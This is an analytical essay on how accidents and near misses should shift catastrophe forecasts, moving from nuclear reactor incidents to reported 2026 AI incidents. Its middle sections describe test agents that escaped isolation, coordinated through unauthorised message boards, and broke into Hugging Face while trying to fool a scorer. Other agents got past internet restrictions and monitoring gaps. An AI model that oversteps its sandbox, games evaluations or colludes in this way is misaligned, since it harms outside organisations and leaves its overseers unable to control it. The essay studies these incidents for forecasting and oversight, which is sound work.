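A presidential commission led by John Kemeny and a special inquiry set up by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, investigated the accident. The NRC's action plan called for redesigned control rooms and more training, and its inspectors began to watch plants more closely. The electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants and share lessons. By the end of 1980, every American company running or building a nuclear plant had joined.

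*Learning by accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) describes how much the industry spent on its response. Between 1979 and 1989 the number of training staff grew eightfold. The companies' full-scale control-room simulators increased from 12 in 1979 to 71 by 1988. The number of operating plants grew by only 66% in the decade after the accident.

To find out whether safety improved, David and colleagues studied 47 plants that had been running since before 1976. Core damage is too rare to compare across a few years, so they looked at unplanned shutdowns. Most of these begin with a scram, in which control rods drop quickly into the core to stop the reaction. A scram at high power strains the equipment severely and can lead to other failures.

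David and colleagues estimated the risk of an unplanned shutdown while a reactor was running, adjusting for how recently it had refuelled and how long its last outage had been. Counting shutdowns would have been misleading, because plants spent more time out of service after the accident, and a reactor that is already off can't shut down unexpectedly. Compared with 1976–1979, the average risk was 20% lower in 1980–1985 and 49% lower in 1986–1991.

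This doesn't prove that the reforms worked, because plants usually become more reliable as their staff gain experience. But other research suggested that this improvement slows sharply after about ten years. At these 47 plants, improvement sped up in the second decade, when the slow work of retraining staff and rebuilding control rooms would have begun to take effect.

The riskiest plants also improved the most. Of the 15 plants with the highest risk before the accident, 12 improved significantly, compared with three of the 15 with the lowest. Regulators would naturally have concentrated on the worst plants. David and colleagues reject the explanation that some of these plants had only had a run of bad luck before 1979 and would have improved anyway, because the best plants should then have got worse, and they didn't.

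They still say they can't give a definitive answer. All 47 plants were American and subject to the same reforms, so there was no comparison group. And a plant with few unplanned shutdowns might not be safe. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island had the lowest shutdown risk of all 47 before the accident, although its cooling system had the same valve flaw that helped wreck the reactor next door.

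*Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) treats the Three Mile Island accident as a "natural experiment" that suddenly and permanently made regulation stricter. This is close to asking what would happen if someone caused a warning shot. The assumption is reasonable for the timing, since nobody chose March 1979, but some of the reforms might have come without the accident. In 1978 an expert committee had already recommended that the NRC analyse minor failures for signs of worse to come. The NRC began doing so in the summer of 1979, so the accident may only have brought that change forward.

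The total danger depends on the number of reactors running. If each reactor's risk of an unplanned shutdown halved while the number of reactors grew by 66%, the country would have had only about 17% fewer unplanned shutdowns.

Official estimates of core damage didn't fall straight away. In 1990 the NRC repeated its risk analysis for five reactors and estimated an average of 8.9 cases of core damage per 100,000 reactor-years, 78% higher than the 1975 estimate. The accident had taught engineers about failures they had underrated, while the reforms had presumably made those failures less likely. Methods had also improved, and some of the reactors were different. The 1990 figure combines all these effects, and we can't separate them using that figure alone. By 2008 an industry estimate was 2 per 100,000.

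### Giving each near miss a score

The programme that the NRC began in 1979 provides a better record of what incidents reveal. Its analysts look for precursors, events that could have led to core damage but didn't. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how they score one. If the reactor tripped or lost outside power, they calculate the chance that core damage would have followed, given which safety systems were working. If a safety system was simply out of order for a while, they calculate how much this added to the chance of core damage during that period. An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million.

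The score measures how close the plant came to disaster with the equipment it had at the time, so it excludes the effect of any later fixes. *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that the programme evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005. Only 262 passed the threshold, and 26 scored above one in 1,000.

*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk, so the number of incidents can be a poor guide to danger.

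The NRC also uses these figures as evidence that its work is effective, which is a causal claim. Hunter found no significant trend over those ten years and concluded that, since risk was not rising, risk management by the plants' owners and oversight by the NRC remained effective. Four years earlier, the NRC's *Transmittal of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2020 Annual Report* (2021) had drawn the same conclusion about oversight from falling trends. Both patterns are compatible with effective oversight, but also with equipment that improved for other reasons. To separate these explanations, we would need to estimate how many precursors there would have been with weaker oversight.

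### How far Fukushima should have moved the estimates

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to core melts in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Two months later, two French authors divided the four reactors destroyed at Chernobyl and Fukushima by 14,000 reactor-years of world experience, then multiplied the result by the number of reactors in Europe and 30 years. They concluded that the risk of an accident in Europe within 30 years was more than 100%. Their calculation gives 1.22, which is an expected number of accidents, not a probability. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate, the probability of at least one is about 71%.

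Escobar Rangel and Lévêque compare four statistical models. They count any core melt as an accident, which gives nine before Fukushima, and treat the three melts at Fukushima as one event.

| Assumption about safety over time | Core melts before Fukushima | Core melts after Fukushima | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate has never changed | 1 in 1,620 reactor-years | 1 in 1,500 | up 8% |
| The rate has never changed, and the NRC's 1990 study is a starting point | 1 in 2,460 | 1 in 2,280 | up 8% |
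| The rate falls steadily over time | 1 in 103,000 | 1 in 31,000 | 3.3 times higher |
| The rate drifts, so recent years count for more | 1 in 22,600 | 1 in 510 | 44 times higher |

If the accident rate has never changed, 433 reactors should have a core melt about every four years, and a tenth accident would add little to the evidence from the first nine. But if reactors have become much safer, the early accidents belong to a more dangerous period, and a core melt should now happen less than once every 200 years. Another accident would then be much more surprising, so it should change the estimate much more.

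The first two models fit the record badly. At a constant rate of one core melt per 1,620 reactor-years, 400 reactors would have had about five between 1990 and 2010, but there were none. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also found a statistically significant fall in the rate over time, and their tests rejected the assumption that accidents are independent from year to year.

The post-Fukushima estimate from the paper's preferred model, the fourth, implies nearly one core melt somewhere in the world every year, but nothing close to that rate has occurred since. The size of the jump in the estimate is also uncertain, because the paper's abstract gives a factor of ten and its results give a factor of 44.

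The two economists defend a large increase on other grounds. Scientists had documented waves of more than ten metres in the area by the 1980s, but the plant's operator ignored the finding, and so did a safety agency that had become too close to the industry. The accident therefore showed that a rich democracy could fail to act on a known danger, and other countries might have similar plants and agencies. This is evidence about how well institutions responded to earlier warnings, so a forecaster who had relied on regulators to keep reactors safe should have become more worried.

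These models also make it easy to count reforms twice. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque attribute the falling rate partly to lessons from earlier accidents, so a model with a downward trend already includes past responses. Projecting that trend forward assumes that reforms will continue. Reducing the estimate again to allow for reforms after Fukushima would count at least some of them twice.

More data hasn't produced agreement on the risk of a major nuclear accident. Bizet and Lévêque (2016), in *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents*, say that past events suggest about one in 10,000 reactor-years, while engineering studies suggest one in a million. For 400 reactors, these rates imply an accident every 25 years or every 2,500 years.

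### Near misses that make people feel safer

The precursor programme scores a near miss by what could have happened, whereas people without such a procedure may judge it by how it ended. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager who had a near miss about as highly as the successful one, and rated both much higher than the one who failed.

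In a second set of experiments, participants read data about the risk of failure before choosing between a safer and a riskier option. One group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses and was more likely to choose the riskier option. Dillon and Tinsley's explanation is that people distinguish poorly between the risk they calculate and the risk they feel. The near misses made the danger feel smaller, even though both groups had the same failure data.

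It is sometimes reasonable to feel reassured by a good outcome. Suppose a family doesn't know whether the trees around their house are sound or rotten, and thinks each equally likely. A hurricane has a 10% chance of damaging the house if the trees are sound and 50% if they are rotten, so the overall risk is 30%. If a hurricane passes and the house is undamaged, that is some evidence that the trees are sound, and the risk from the next hurricane falls to 24%.

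But the family may find a tree lying two metres from the house. Suppose a falling tree hits the house half the time, so that a tree falls in 20% of hurricanes if the trees are sound and in every hurricane if they are rotten. A tree that falls and misses is then five times as likely if the trees are rotten as if they are sound. The family's estimate of the risk from the next hurricane should rise to 43%, even though the house is still undamaged.

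Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that a near miss can make people more or less cautious. The scenarios, in which a good outcome depended on chance, included a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw the near miss as a disaster that didn't happen took more risks afterwards, while people who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The way someone describes an incident could therefore affect the response as much as the incident itself.

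In the worked example, a warning shot raised the chance of a strong response from 10% to 50%. If people instead took it as reassurance and the chance fell to 5%, causing a warning shot would raise the risk of catastrophe from 20.9% to 21.5%. These experiments concern individuals making hypothetical choices, and a government with a procedure for investigating incidents may do better. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a harmless incident will help.

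### What carries over to AI

The calculation for Three Mile Island needed a count of reactor-years, and AI has no obvious equivalent. We could count models, users, or hours of work by AI agents, but each would give a different rate, and it isn't clear that any of them measures exposure to catastrophe.

Reactors also change slowly. Many run for decades, so last year's record is a fairly good guide to this year's risk. Even so, in Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's preferred model, evidence loses about 19% of its weight each year and has 13% left after ten years. Developers replace their leading AI models within months, and new models can do things the old ones couldn't, so a long safe record with earlier models should probably count for much less than a similar record for reactors.

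Engineers know how a core melts, so they can list the safety systems that would have to fail and calculate how likely that is. Nobody has a comparable list for an AI catastrophe, and experts disagree about what the steps would be. People can also survive a core melt and study it, as they had done several times before 1979. If an AI catastrophe means extinction, nobody could use the first one to correct an estimate.

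Even with ten accidents and about 15,000 reactor-years of data, Fukushima increased the estimated accident risk by anywhere from 8% to 44-fold, depending on which reasonable model was chosen. Forecasters have no AI catastrophes to count, so they should expect to disagree at least as widely about the evidential effect of an AI warning shot.

The causal effects may not transfer well to AI either. In 1979 most American electricity companies had local monopolies, so a company lost little by telling another about a faulty valve. AI companies compete for the same customers and may be less willing to share what went wrong. Still, the industry's response to Three Mile Island shows that large reforms can follow an accident that killed nobody. It also shows that the benefits of reform may take more than five years to appear in the data, which could be too late if AI develops quickly.

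It seems possible to borrow the precursor programme's habit of asking which safeguards were still in place when an incident ended. At the logistics company in the opening example, an odd bill exposed the agent by luck. Nobody was hurt, which might reassure people, but investigators could still ask what else would have caught the agent if the bill hadn't arrived. They could answer in words, though they couldn't turn the answer into a probability as the NRC does.

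## The AI incidents of 2026: evidence, responses and movements in forecasts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which each agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve a secret value. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways around both restrictions. Some left messages for one another, and over several days a large group entered parts of Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's research network and took a limited amount of private data.

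OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the attack a "warning shot" for the company and for the world. It also explains what else could have stopped the attack, which is the question nuclear regulators ask about a near miss. OpenAI has automatic monitors that read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but they weren't running on these tests. The company estimates that the monitors' current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

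Luck may have limited the damage. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and outside investigators couldn't find out why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

### What the agents were after

Those investigators were two staff members of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack.

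Most of the activity began with tasks that the agents couldn't solve. According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon used a shortcut to work out the secret values. But after reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the values and fail them for cheating.

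The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the answer, so they could have submitted what they had and passed. Instead, they spent days trying to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

Wijk and colleagues used an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to classify the reasoning of 100 agents from the hour when most joined the attack. It classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as seeking to help other agents. An agent could have several reasons. The investigators didn't have time to check the classifications closely, and GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack.

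There was little sign of a plan against people. The agents' reasoning often dealt with getting past the scorer and automatic security checks, but rarely with deceiving a human. However, the agents regularly noted that the attack was outside their task, and most carried on. One wrote that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. The investigators searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did so.

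### How much likelier the attack is if alignment is hard

To use the attack as evidence, a forecaster needs its likelihood ratio, and the published facts support at least two answers.

One view is that the tests would have gone wrong either way. Haldar's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* describes the attack as a systems problem more than an alignment problem. OpenAI had given a very persistent model a set of tasks, some of them impossible, without the safeguards it uses for customers. It had also launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some of which could run for days.

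An incident is weaker evidence that alignment is hard when a company runs more agents, because even rare misbehaviour is then likely to turn up. Suppose that one agent in 10,000 would start something like this if alignment is hard, and one in 30,000 if it is easy. With 1,000 agents, at least one incident is almost three times as likely in the hard case as in the easy one. With 30,000, the chance is 95% in the hard case and 63% in the easy one, so the ratio falls to 1.5.

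The other answer is that the attack shows the kind of failure that makes alignment hard. The test's instructions limited the agents to one method, and the agents understood this. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the attack a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways that nobody intended. OpenAI had invested heavily in finding and correcting this kind of cheating. But when it reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model, it found that complex cheating had become more common as training went on, and that training had then reinforced it.

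OpenAI also believes that the unauthorised messages came from training agents to cooperate on shared tasks. The agents learned a broader habit than the one the developers meant to teach. If that happens easily, and developers can't predict it, a forecaster could reasonably think the attack three times as likely in a hard world as in an easy one.

With even initial odds, a ratio of 1.5 raises the chance that alignment is hard to 60%, while the worked example's ratio of three raises it to 75%. With that example's other numbers, the catastrophe estimate after the attack is 19.2% for a ratio of 1.5 and 23.25% for a ratio of three. The ratios are illustrative, but people do disagree about the facts behind them.

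It would help to know what share of agents misbehaved, but this has the same problem as counting reactor-years. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that over 90% joined in. But the 700 attackers were less than 4% of all the agents that OpenAI launched. The first group consists largely of agents that had already looked for a way to cheat, and the second includes many that had solvable tasks or never saw the board. Neither figure measures how a typical agent would behave if it had the opportunity.

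OpenAI's follow-up test supports the more hopeful reading. With the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT, its tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100, so fairly ordinary measures seem to help a great deal. But a hundredfold reduction from 700 agents would still leave seven, and the measures only restrain the tendency that training produced. The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that better safeguards won't be enough as models improve. He says developers need to fix the training itself, and that "We do not know how to do that."

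The investigators couldn't settle the matter because their agreement with OpenAI excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. They did establish that the main model was an internal research model, that OpenAI didn't intend to release it, and that nobody had built it specifically to misbehave, which rules out the most innocent explanation. But their findings don't show how much effort had gone into aligning the model, which we would need to know to judge how hard alignment is.

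### Bad news about the developers

Even if the tests were to blame, the attack isn't reassuring. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security staff who handled it didn't understand what the messages meant. They closed the known route, rebuilt the software and let testing resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

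This resembles the evidence from Fukushima, where the operator had ignored findings about large waves. A forecaster might decide that the attack is almost no evidence about alignment difficulty and still raise her catastrophe estimate because she had assumed that a leading laboratory would notice and act on such a problem within weeks, in which case carelessness is the confounder.

She might also have already expected the attack. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, thezvi lists many earlier escapes from test environments and warnings that something like this was likely. Someone who had followed them closely had less to learn in July than someone who first heard of the problem from the news.

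The same reasoning applies to the summer's other incidents. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). If the two companies' incidents were independent evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of three, multiplying the ratios would raise the chance that alignment is hard from 50% to 90%. They probably aren't independent. Laboratories test their models in similar ways and compete on similar schedules, so a shared weakness in testing could explain both. The first incident may also have prompted companies to search their records, in which case a cluster of disclosures doesn't mean that incidents had become more common.

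### What people did, and what they were responding to

By the end of September the list of responses was long, but it mixes several causes.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models meant for release and moved staff to security and alignment work. It now requires monitoring whenever models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools in this kind of training or in tests. After the most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and are otherwise expected to pause the activity. OpenAI describes its new safeguards as a response to the attack "and, separately," to the abilities of its next model, Astra. It would presumably have tightened security for Astra anyway, so we can't attribute the whole change to the July attack.

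Other companies responded with more AI. According to Platformer, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share open tools for protecting software and agents. The alliance grew out of frustration that Hugging Face couldn't use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to defend itself and had turned to Chinese ones. The attack clearly helped cause this response, but it is hard to say whether the alliance makes a catastrophe less likely, because open tools could both help defenders everywhere and spread abilities that attackers want.

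On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work within AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026). Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also argued that AI systems were starting to speed up their own development, which would be a reason for caution even if no agent had attacked anybody.

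Later in the month, OpenAI paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the pause to 20 September, when an agent in training got past its internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had also dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

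The American government took a different line. President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Three days later he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which Associated Press covered in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). New York has a binding law, the RAISE Act, but it can't be a response to what happened in July, because Mondaq published *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* in April.

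| Date (2026) | Response | What prompted it | Link to the July attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| By April | New York finalises the RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Earlier concerns | None, already under way |
| Late July | Nvidia's alliance for open security tools | Hugging Face's trouble defending itself | Direct |
| August | OpenAI pauses some training and adds monitoring | The attack and, separately, Astra's abilities | Partial |
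| 12 September | Amodei's three proposals, and OpenAI's matching pledge | Partly AI speeding up its own development | Unclear |
| By 25 September | OpenAI's wider pause | An agent's escape on 20 September | Indirect |
| 26 September | Trump rejects "brakes" | Calls to slow down | Opposes a stronger response |
| 28 September (reported) | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Its behaviour in internal tests | Indirect |
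| 29 September | White House accord | Concern about companies' internal controls | Unclear |

To estimate the causal effect of the July attack, we would have to compare this record with a 2026 in which the attack never happened. The RAISE Act would still exist, Astra would still have led OpenAI to tighten its security, and Amodei might well have published a similar essay. The alliance, the outside investigation and some of the monitoring would most clearly be missing. The later rows are harder to attribute, because the attack may have made OpenAI quicker to stop for problems that it would once have patched without stopping.

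The new monitoring also changes what we can learn from later incidents. If it works, fewer agents will reach an outside company, whether alignment is hard or easy. A 2027 with few incidents would then be weaker evidence that alignment is easy than such a year would have been before the monitoring.

### Estimates before and after July

No public series appears to include estimates of catastrophe from the same people, answering the same question, shortly before and after the July 2026 attack. This makes it hard to tell whether the attack changed what forecasters believe about catastrophe.

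The available estimates have the wrong dates or concern the wrong event. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, published in September, gives about 20% for Elon Musk, 10–25% for Amodei and 10–20% for the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. The article doesn't date these estimates, so we can't tell whether any of the three had changed his mind. The figures also cover different outcomes, since some people mean extinction and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Hinton says that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess."

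The regular forecasting series mostly concern timing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey on when artificial general intelligence will arrive. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, also forecasts timing. A list of questions on the forecasting site Metaculus gives dates for general AI, but it is from 26 July, five days after OpenAI's disclosure. A capable swarm of agents might bring those dates forward, but a change in timing wouldn't show how much more dangerous people thought AI had become.

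A better series would still give only the sum of the evidential and causal effects. In the worked example, the forecaster's estimate rises from 18.42% to 23.25% when she hears of the attack in July. By October she has seen the response, and her estimate is 15.5% if she judges it strong and 31% if she judges it weak.

A survey that reached her only in June and October would record a fall of about three points or a rise of nearly 13 in her catastrophe estimate. In both cases, her probability that alignment is hard has risen from 50% to 75%. The fall would look like good news about AI, although it came from people responding well to the incidents.

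Surveying her in July as well would help, but it wouldn't isolate the causal effect of the attack. Her July estimate already included an even chance of a strong response, so the drop from 23.25% to 15.5% measures how much better the response was than she had expected. The three participants in the 2023 survey who lowered their estimates as politicians took notice were also reacting to a better response than they had expected.

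As in the surveys, forecasters with opposite views could arrive at the same figure. One who puts the likelihood ratio at 1.5 and the chance of a strong response at 50% arrives at 19.2%, and so does one who puts the ratio at three and the chance of a strong response at 76%.

### Whether the warnings brought an adequate response

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, set out a pessimistic case in August 2025, almost a year before the incidents, so we can compare its predictions with what happened. It predicts that each attempt by an AI to escape will be a little more competent than the last, and that people will treat it as an old story. It also predicts that companies will respond to a disaster by asking for more AI. Its site gives the example of a terrorist using AI to make a bioweapon, after which laboratories might argue for racing ahead to build better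 defences.

The second prediction has held up fairly well. Nvidia's alliance is pushing for more widely shared AI, and the companies are still racing. OpenAI's largest planned training run was on hold when the company published its account on 26 August and restarted two days later, according to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026). The next notable escape came within a month.

Like the "escalating" warning shots in the surveys, that repeat is evidence about the response as well as about alignment. OpenAI had spent August improving isolation and monitoring, and an agent still got out. But safeguards that don't prevent an attempt can still be useful if they limit the damage. This time OpenAI stopped the affected run, and the agent apparently reached a chatbot rather than another company's servers. In the spring, similar behaviour had continued for weeks after a team first noticed it.

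The first prediction looks weaker. Each new incident in 2026 seems to have made OpenAI more cautious, to the point of pausing nearly all tool use by its best models and losing a planned release. OpenAI says that its August measures alone caused significant cost and delay. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whom thezvi quotes, expects confidence in safety to increasingly set the pace of development, and wants tools that would let laboratories and countries coordinate on it. OpenAI has not shrugged off the incidents, but the site's account included governments among those who would, and the American government has so far declined to require anything.

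A more basic objection is that developers may not be able to learn from AI incidents at all. The website *If Anyone Builds It* compares AI companies unfavourably with NASA after the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, which killed three astronauts. Engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe and redesign the cabin. When an AI model misbehaves, the site argues, developers can only retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare.

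OpenAI's investigation falls in between. It went further than the site expected, since staff found specific habits that had grown during training and the tasks that had triggered them. But OpenAI's alignment remedies are mostly more training. It is rewarding models for stopping when a task is impossible and teaching them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. OpenAI can't yet say, as an Apollo engineer could have, whether the fix removes the underlying tendency or only teaches models not to show it in situations like July's.

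The site also draws a comparison with COVID, where even the possibility that a laboratory leak had started the pandemic didn't lead governments to ban the riskiest virus research. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a shock can produce a drastic response when officials already have a plan, as some American officials did for Iraq before the attacks of September 2001. This may explain why the pledges to admit outside evaluators came so easily. METR and Redwood had just shown that outsiders could read a company's transcripts and publish what they found, an arrangement Wijk and colleagues called an excellent precedent, but nobody had an equally tested plan for slowing the whole industry.

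How adequate the response was depends on the first dispute. If the July attack was mostly a testing failure, then monitoring, isolation and outside evaluators address most of what went wrong, and the optimists have a good case. If training reliably produces agents that will knowingly break the rules to score well, the same measures at best delay the problem. The people who found the attack most alarming therefore have the most reason to think the response fell short.

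## Questions that elicit the evidential and the causal effect separately

Surveys in June and October 2026 would have mixed the evidential and causal effects of the July attack. Five question designs can separate them, some more completely than others. Most require no extra skill from the forecaster, but the question has to specify what she should hold fixed.

### Asking about a real incident and a fluke

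The simplest design asks about the same event twice. Suppose the event is that, by the end of 2030, an AI agent breaks into another organisation's systems without anyone having told it to. A researcher could ask:

- "Suppose you learn in January 2031 that this has happened. What is your probability that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100?"
- "Suppose instead that the same event comes about by a fluke that tells you nothing about how hard alignment is. Everyone else takes it for a real incident and never learns otherwise. What is your probability now?"

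A forecaster who accepted all nine numbers in the worked example would answer 23.25% and 16.5%. She expects the same response in both cases, so the 6.75-point difference comes entirely from what a real incident would teach her about alignment. Without the sentence about everyone else, she might imagine investigators exposing the fluke and governments losing interest.

These two answers don't give the causal effect, because the 16.5% has no baseline. A third question provides one: "Suppose that no such event happens by 2031, for reasons that also tell you nothing about alignment." Her answer should be 20.9%, so causing a warning shot lowers the risk by 4.4 points.

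This third wording is easy to get wrong. For example, "Suppose the event was about to happen and a lucky accident prevented it" tells her that she lives in a world that produces such events, which is nearly all the evidence a real incident would have given her. In the worked example she would answer 29.45%. Comparing that with the 16.5% would suggest a benefit of 13 points, which does not answer any sensible question.

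The main danger is that people can't set the evidence aside when asked to. An expert may feel that a company careless enough to suffer such a fluke is probably careless in other ways, or she may lower her first answer by a few points just to show that she noticed the difference. A researcher can test for this by asking, after each wording, how likely alignment is to be hard. In the worked example, the answer should be 75% after the real incident and 50% after the fluke. If an expert says 60% after the fluke, her second estimate still includes some of the evidence.

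Neither of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 studies used paired wordings. The closest precedents are the laboratory tasks about substances in animals' blood, but participants in those tasks had learned the causal diagram beforehand.

### Writing the response into the event

A question can also specify the response, so the forecaster doesn't have to guess it. The superforecasters in the conditional-trees study gave one question of this kind the highest value of information of the 23 they rated. McCaslin and colleagues' question resolves yes if three things happen by 2050: AI systems kill more than a million people within a year, in one incident or several related ones; a panel of experts finds that no human in charge of the systems intended the deaths; and then, within two years, a panel judges that the world's response has cut the chance of a similar disaster over the following three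 years by less than 10%.

The superforecasters gave this a 6% chance and thought, on average, that it would make extinction 23 times as likely. The question scored 6.34% of the maximum value of information, compared with 3.55% for administrative disempowerment. But only seven people answered it, and much of the score came from one person's strong opinion. When the researchers resampled the answers, the question about shutting down a power-seeking AI outscored the others more reliably.

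This design prevents experts from forgetting to account for the world's response to a disaster. They all estimate the risk after a disaster that the world has failed to deal with, so two experts can't differ merely because one of them assumed that governments would act.

The answer still covers only one of the possible combinations of event and response. A "yes" means both that the disaster happened and that the world didn't respond well, and we can't tell from the multiplier of 23 how much each contributes. A "no" could mean that the disaster never happened, or that it happened and the world responded well, and a forecaster should react quite differently to these two cases.

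The question also defines the response by its results. Suppose governments banned the most dangerous training runs within a month, but the ban did little because alignment was so hard that older systems were dangerous too. A panel would then call the response ineffectual, so a "yes" is partly evidence about how hard alignment is. It is better to define a response by what people did than by whether it worked, just as it is better to define a warning shot by what happened than by how people reacted. "At least two of the five largest economies pass a binding limit on training" would be a cleaner but narrower condition.

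Responses to AI incidents seem to get lost when researchers turn experts' ideas into resolvable questions. The expert who suggested the administrative disempowerment question had described people losing control of their lives and an insufficient response, such as "security theater". The final question covers only the loss of control. Another interviewee described an AI disaster that leads the United States, China and other countries to coordinate closely on alignment. The final version requires an international body on AI standards to exist by 2050, with the United States and China as members, a budget of at least $20 million and leaders who understand existential risk, but it doesn't require a disaster. A third idea was about costly misbehaviour that politicians showed little interest in addressing. The researchers represented the lack of interest by requiring another serious incident at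 least two years after the first, although that could also happen through bad luck.

We can recover the information these questions leave out by asking about every combination. For example, a question could read, "Here are four possible situations at the end of 2032. Divide 100 points among them according to how likely they are. Then give the chance of catastrophe by 2100 in each." In the worked example, a forecaster would fill in the grid like this.

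| | Strong response | No strong response |
|---|---|---|
| Warning shot | 20 points, 15.5% risk | 20 points, 31% risk |
| No warning shot | 6 points, 8% risk | 54 points, 16% risk |

The evidence from the warning shot differs between rows and the response differs between columns, so any difference within a column is evidential. The failed-response question is about the top right cell, and the disaster followed by international coordination belongs in the top left.

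The grid can also give the causal effect without anyone estimating how hard alignment is. We average the two risks in the strong-response column, weighted by how common warning shots are, which gives 40% of 15.5% plus 60% of 8%, or 11%. The same calculation for the other column gives 22%. These are the risks with and without a strong response if the response doesn't depend on whether there was a warning shot. A warning shot brings a strong response half the time, so causing one gives a risk halfway between 11% and 22%, or 16.5%. Preventing one leaves a 10% chance of a strong response, which gives a risk of 20.9%. Both match the figures from the full model.

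Judea Pearl called this method front-door adjustment. Hard cases are more common in worlds with a warning shot than in worlds without one, so the method averages the rows in their original proportions to restore the original mix. It works only if the simple causal diagram correctly omits two arrows, one from the warning shot directly to catastrophe and one from alignment difficulty to the response.

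McCaslin and colleagues came close to this design in a follow-up survey. They took four highly rated questions, including the one about a failed response, and asked seven superforecasters for the probability of each of the sixteen combinations of answers and the risk of extinction in each. A spreadsheet showed them the overall risk their answers implied. The group put the risk of extinction at 10.7 times its overall estimate if all four events happened, and at 0.3 times if none did. None of the four events was a strong response to a disaster, so the survey couldn't separate the two effects.

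### Asking for the parts

A researcher can ask for the numbers that go into an estimate and calculate the estimate herself. This is how people build Bayesian networks from expert judgement. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, like the one for warning shots, with a table of each variable's probabilities given its direct causes.

Catastrophe has two causes in the simple diagram, so its table needs four probabilities. Adding the speed of AI progress as a third cause would raise that to eight, and a fourth cause would raise it to sixteen. McCaslin and colleagues chose conditional trees partly to keep the task manageable for people without statistical training, and their interviewees picked up the basics in about ten minutes. But with a tree, people go straight from the event to a revised estimate, without estimating how likely the event would be if alignment were hard.

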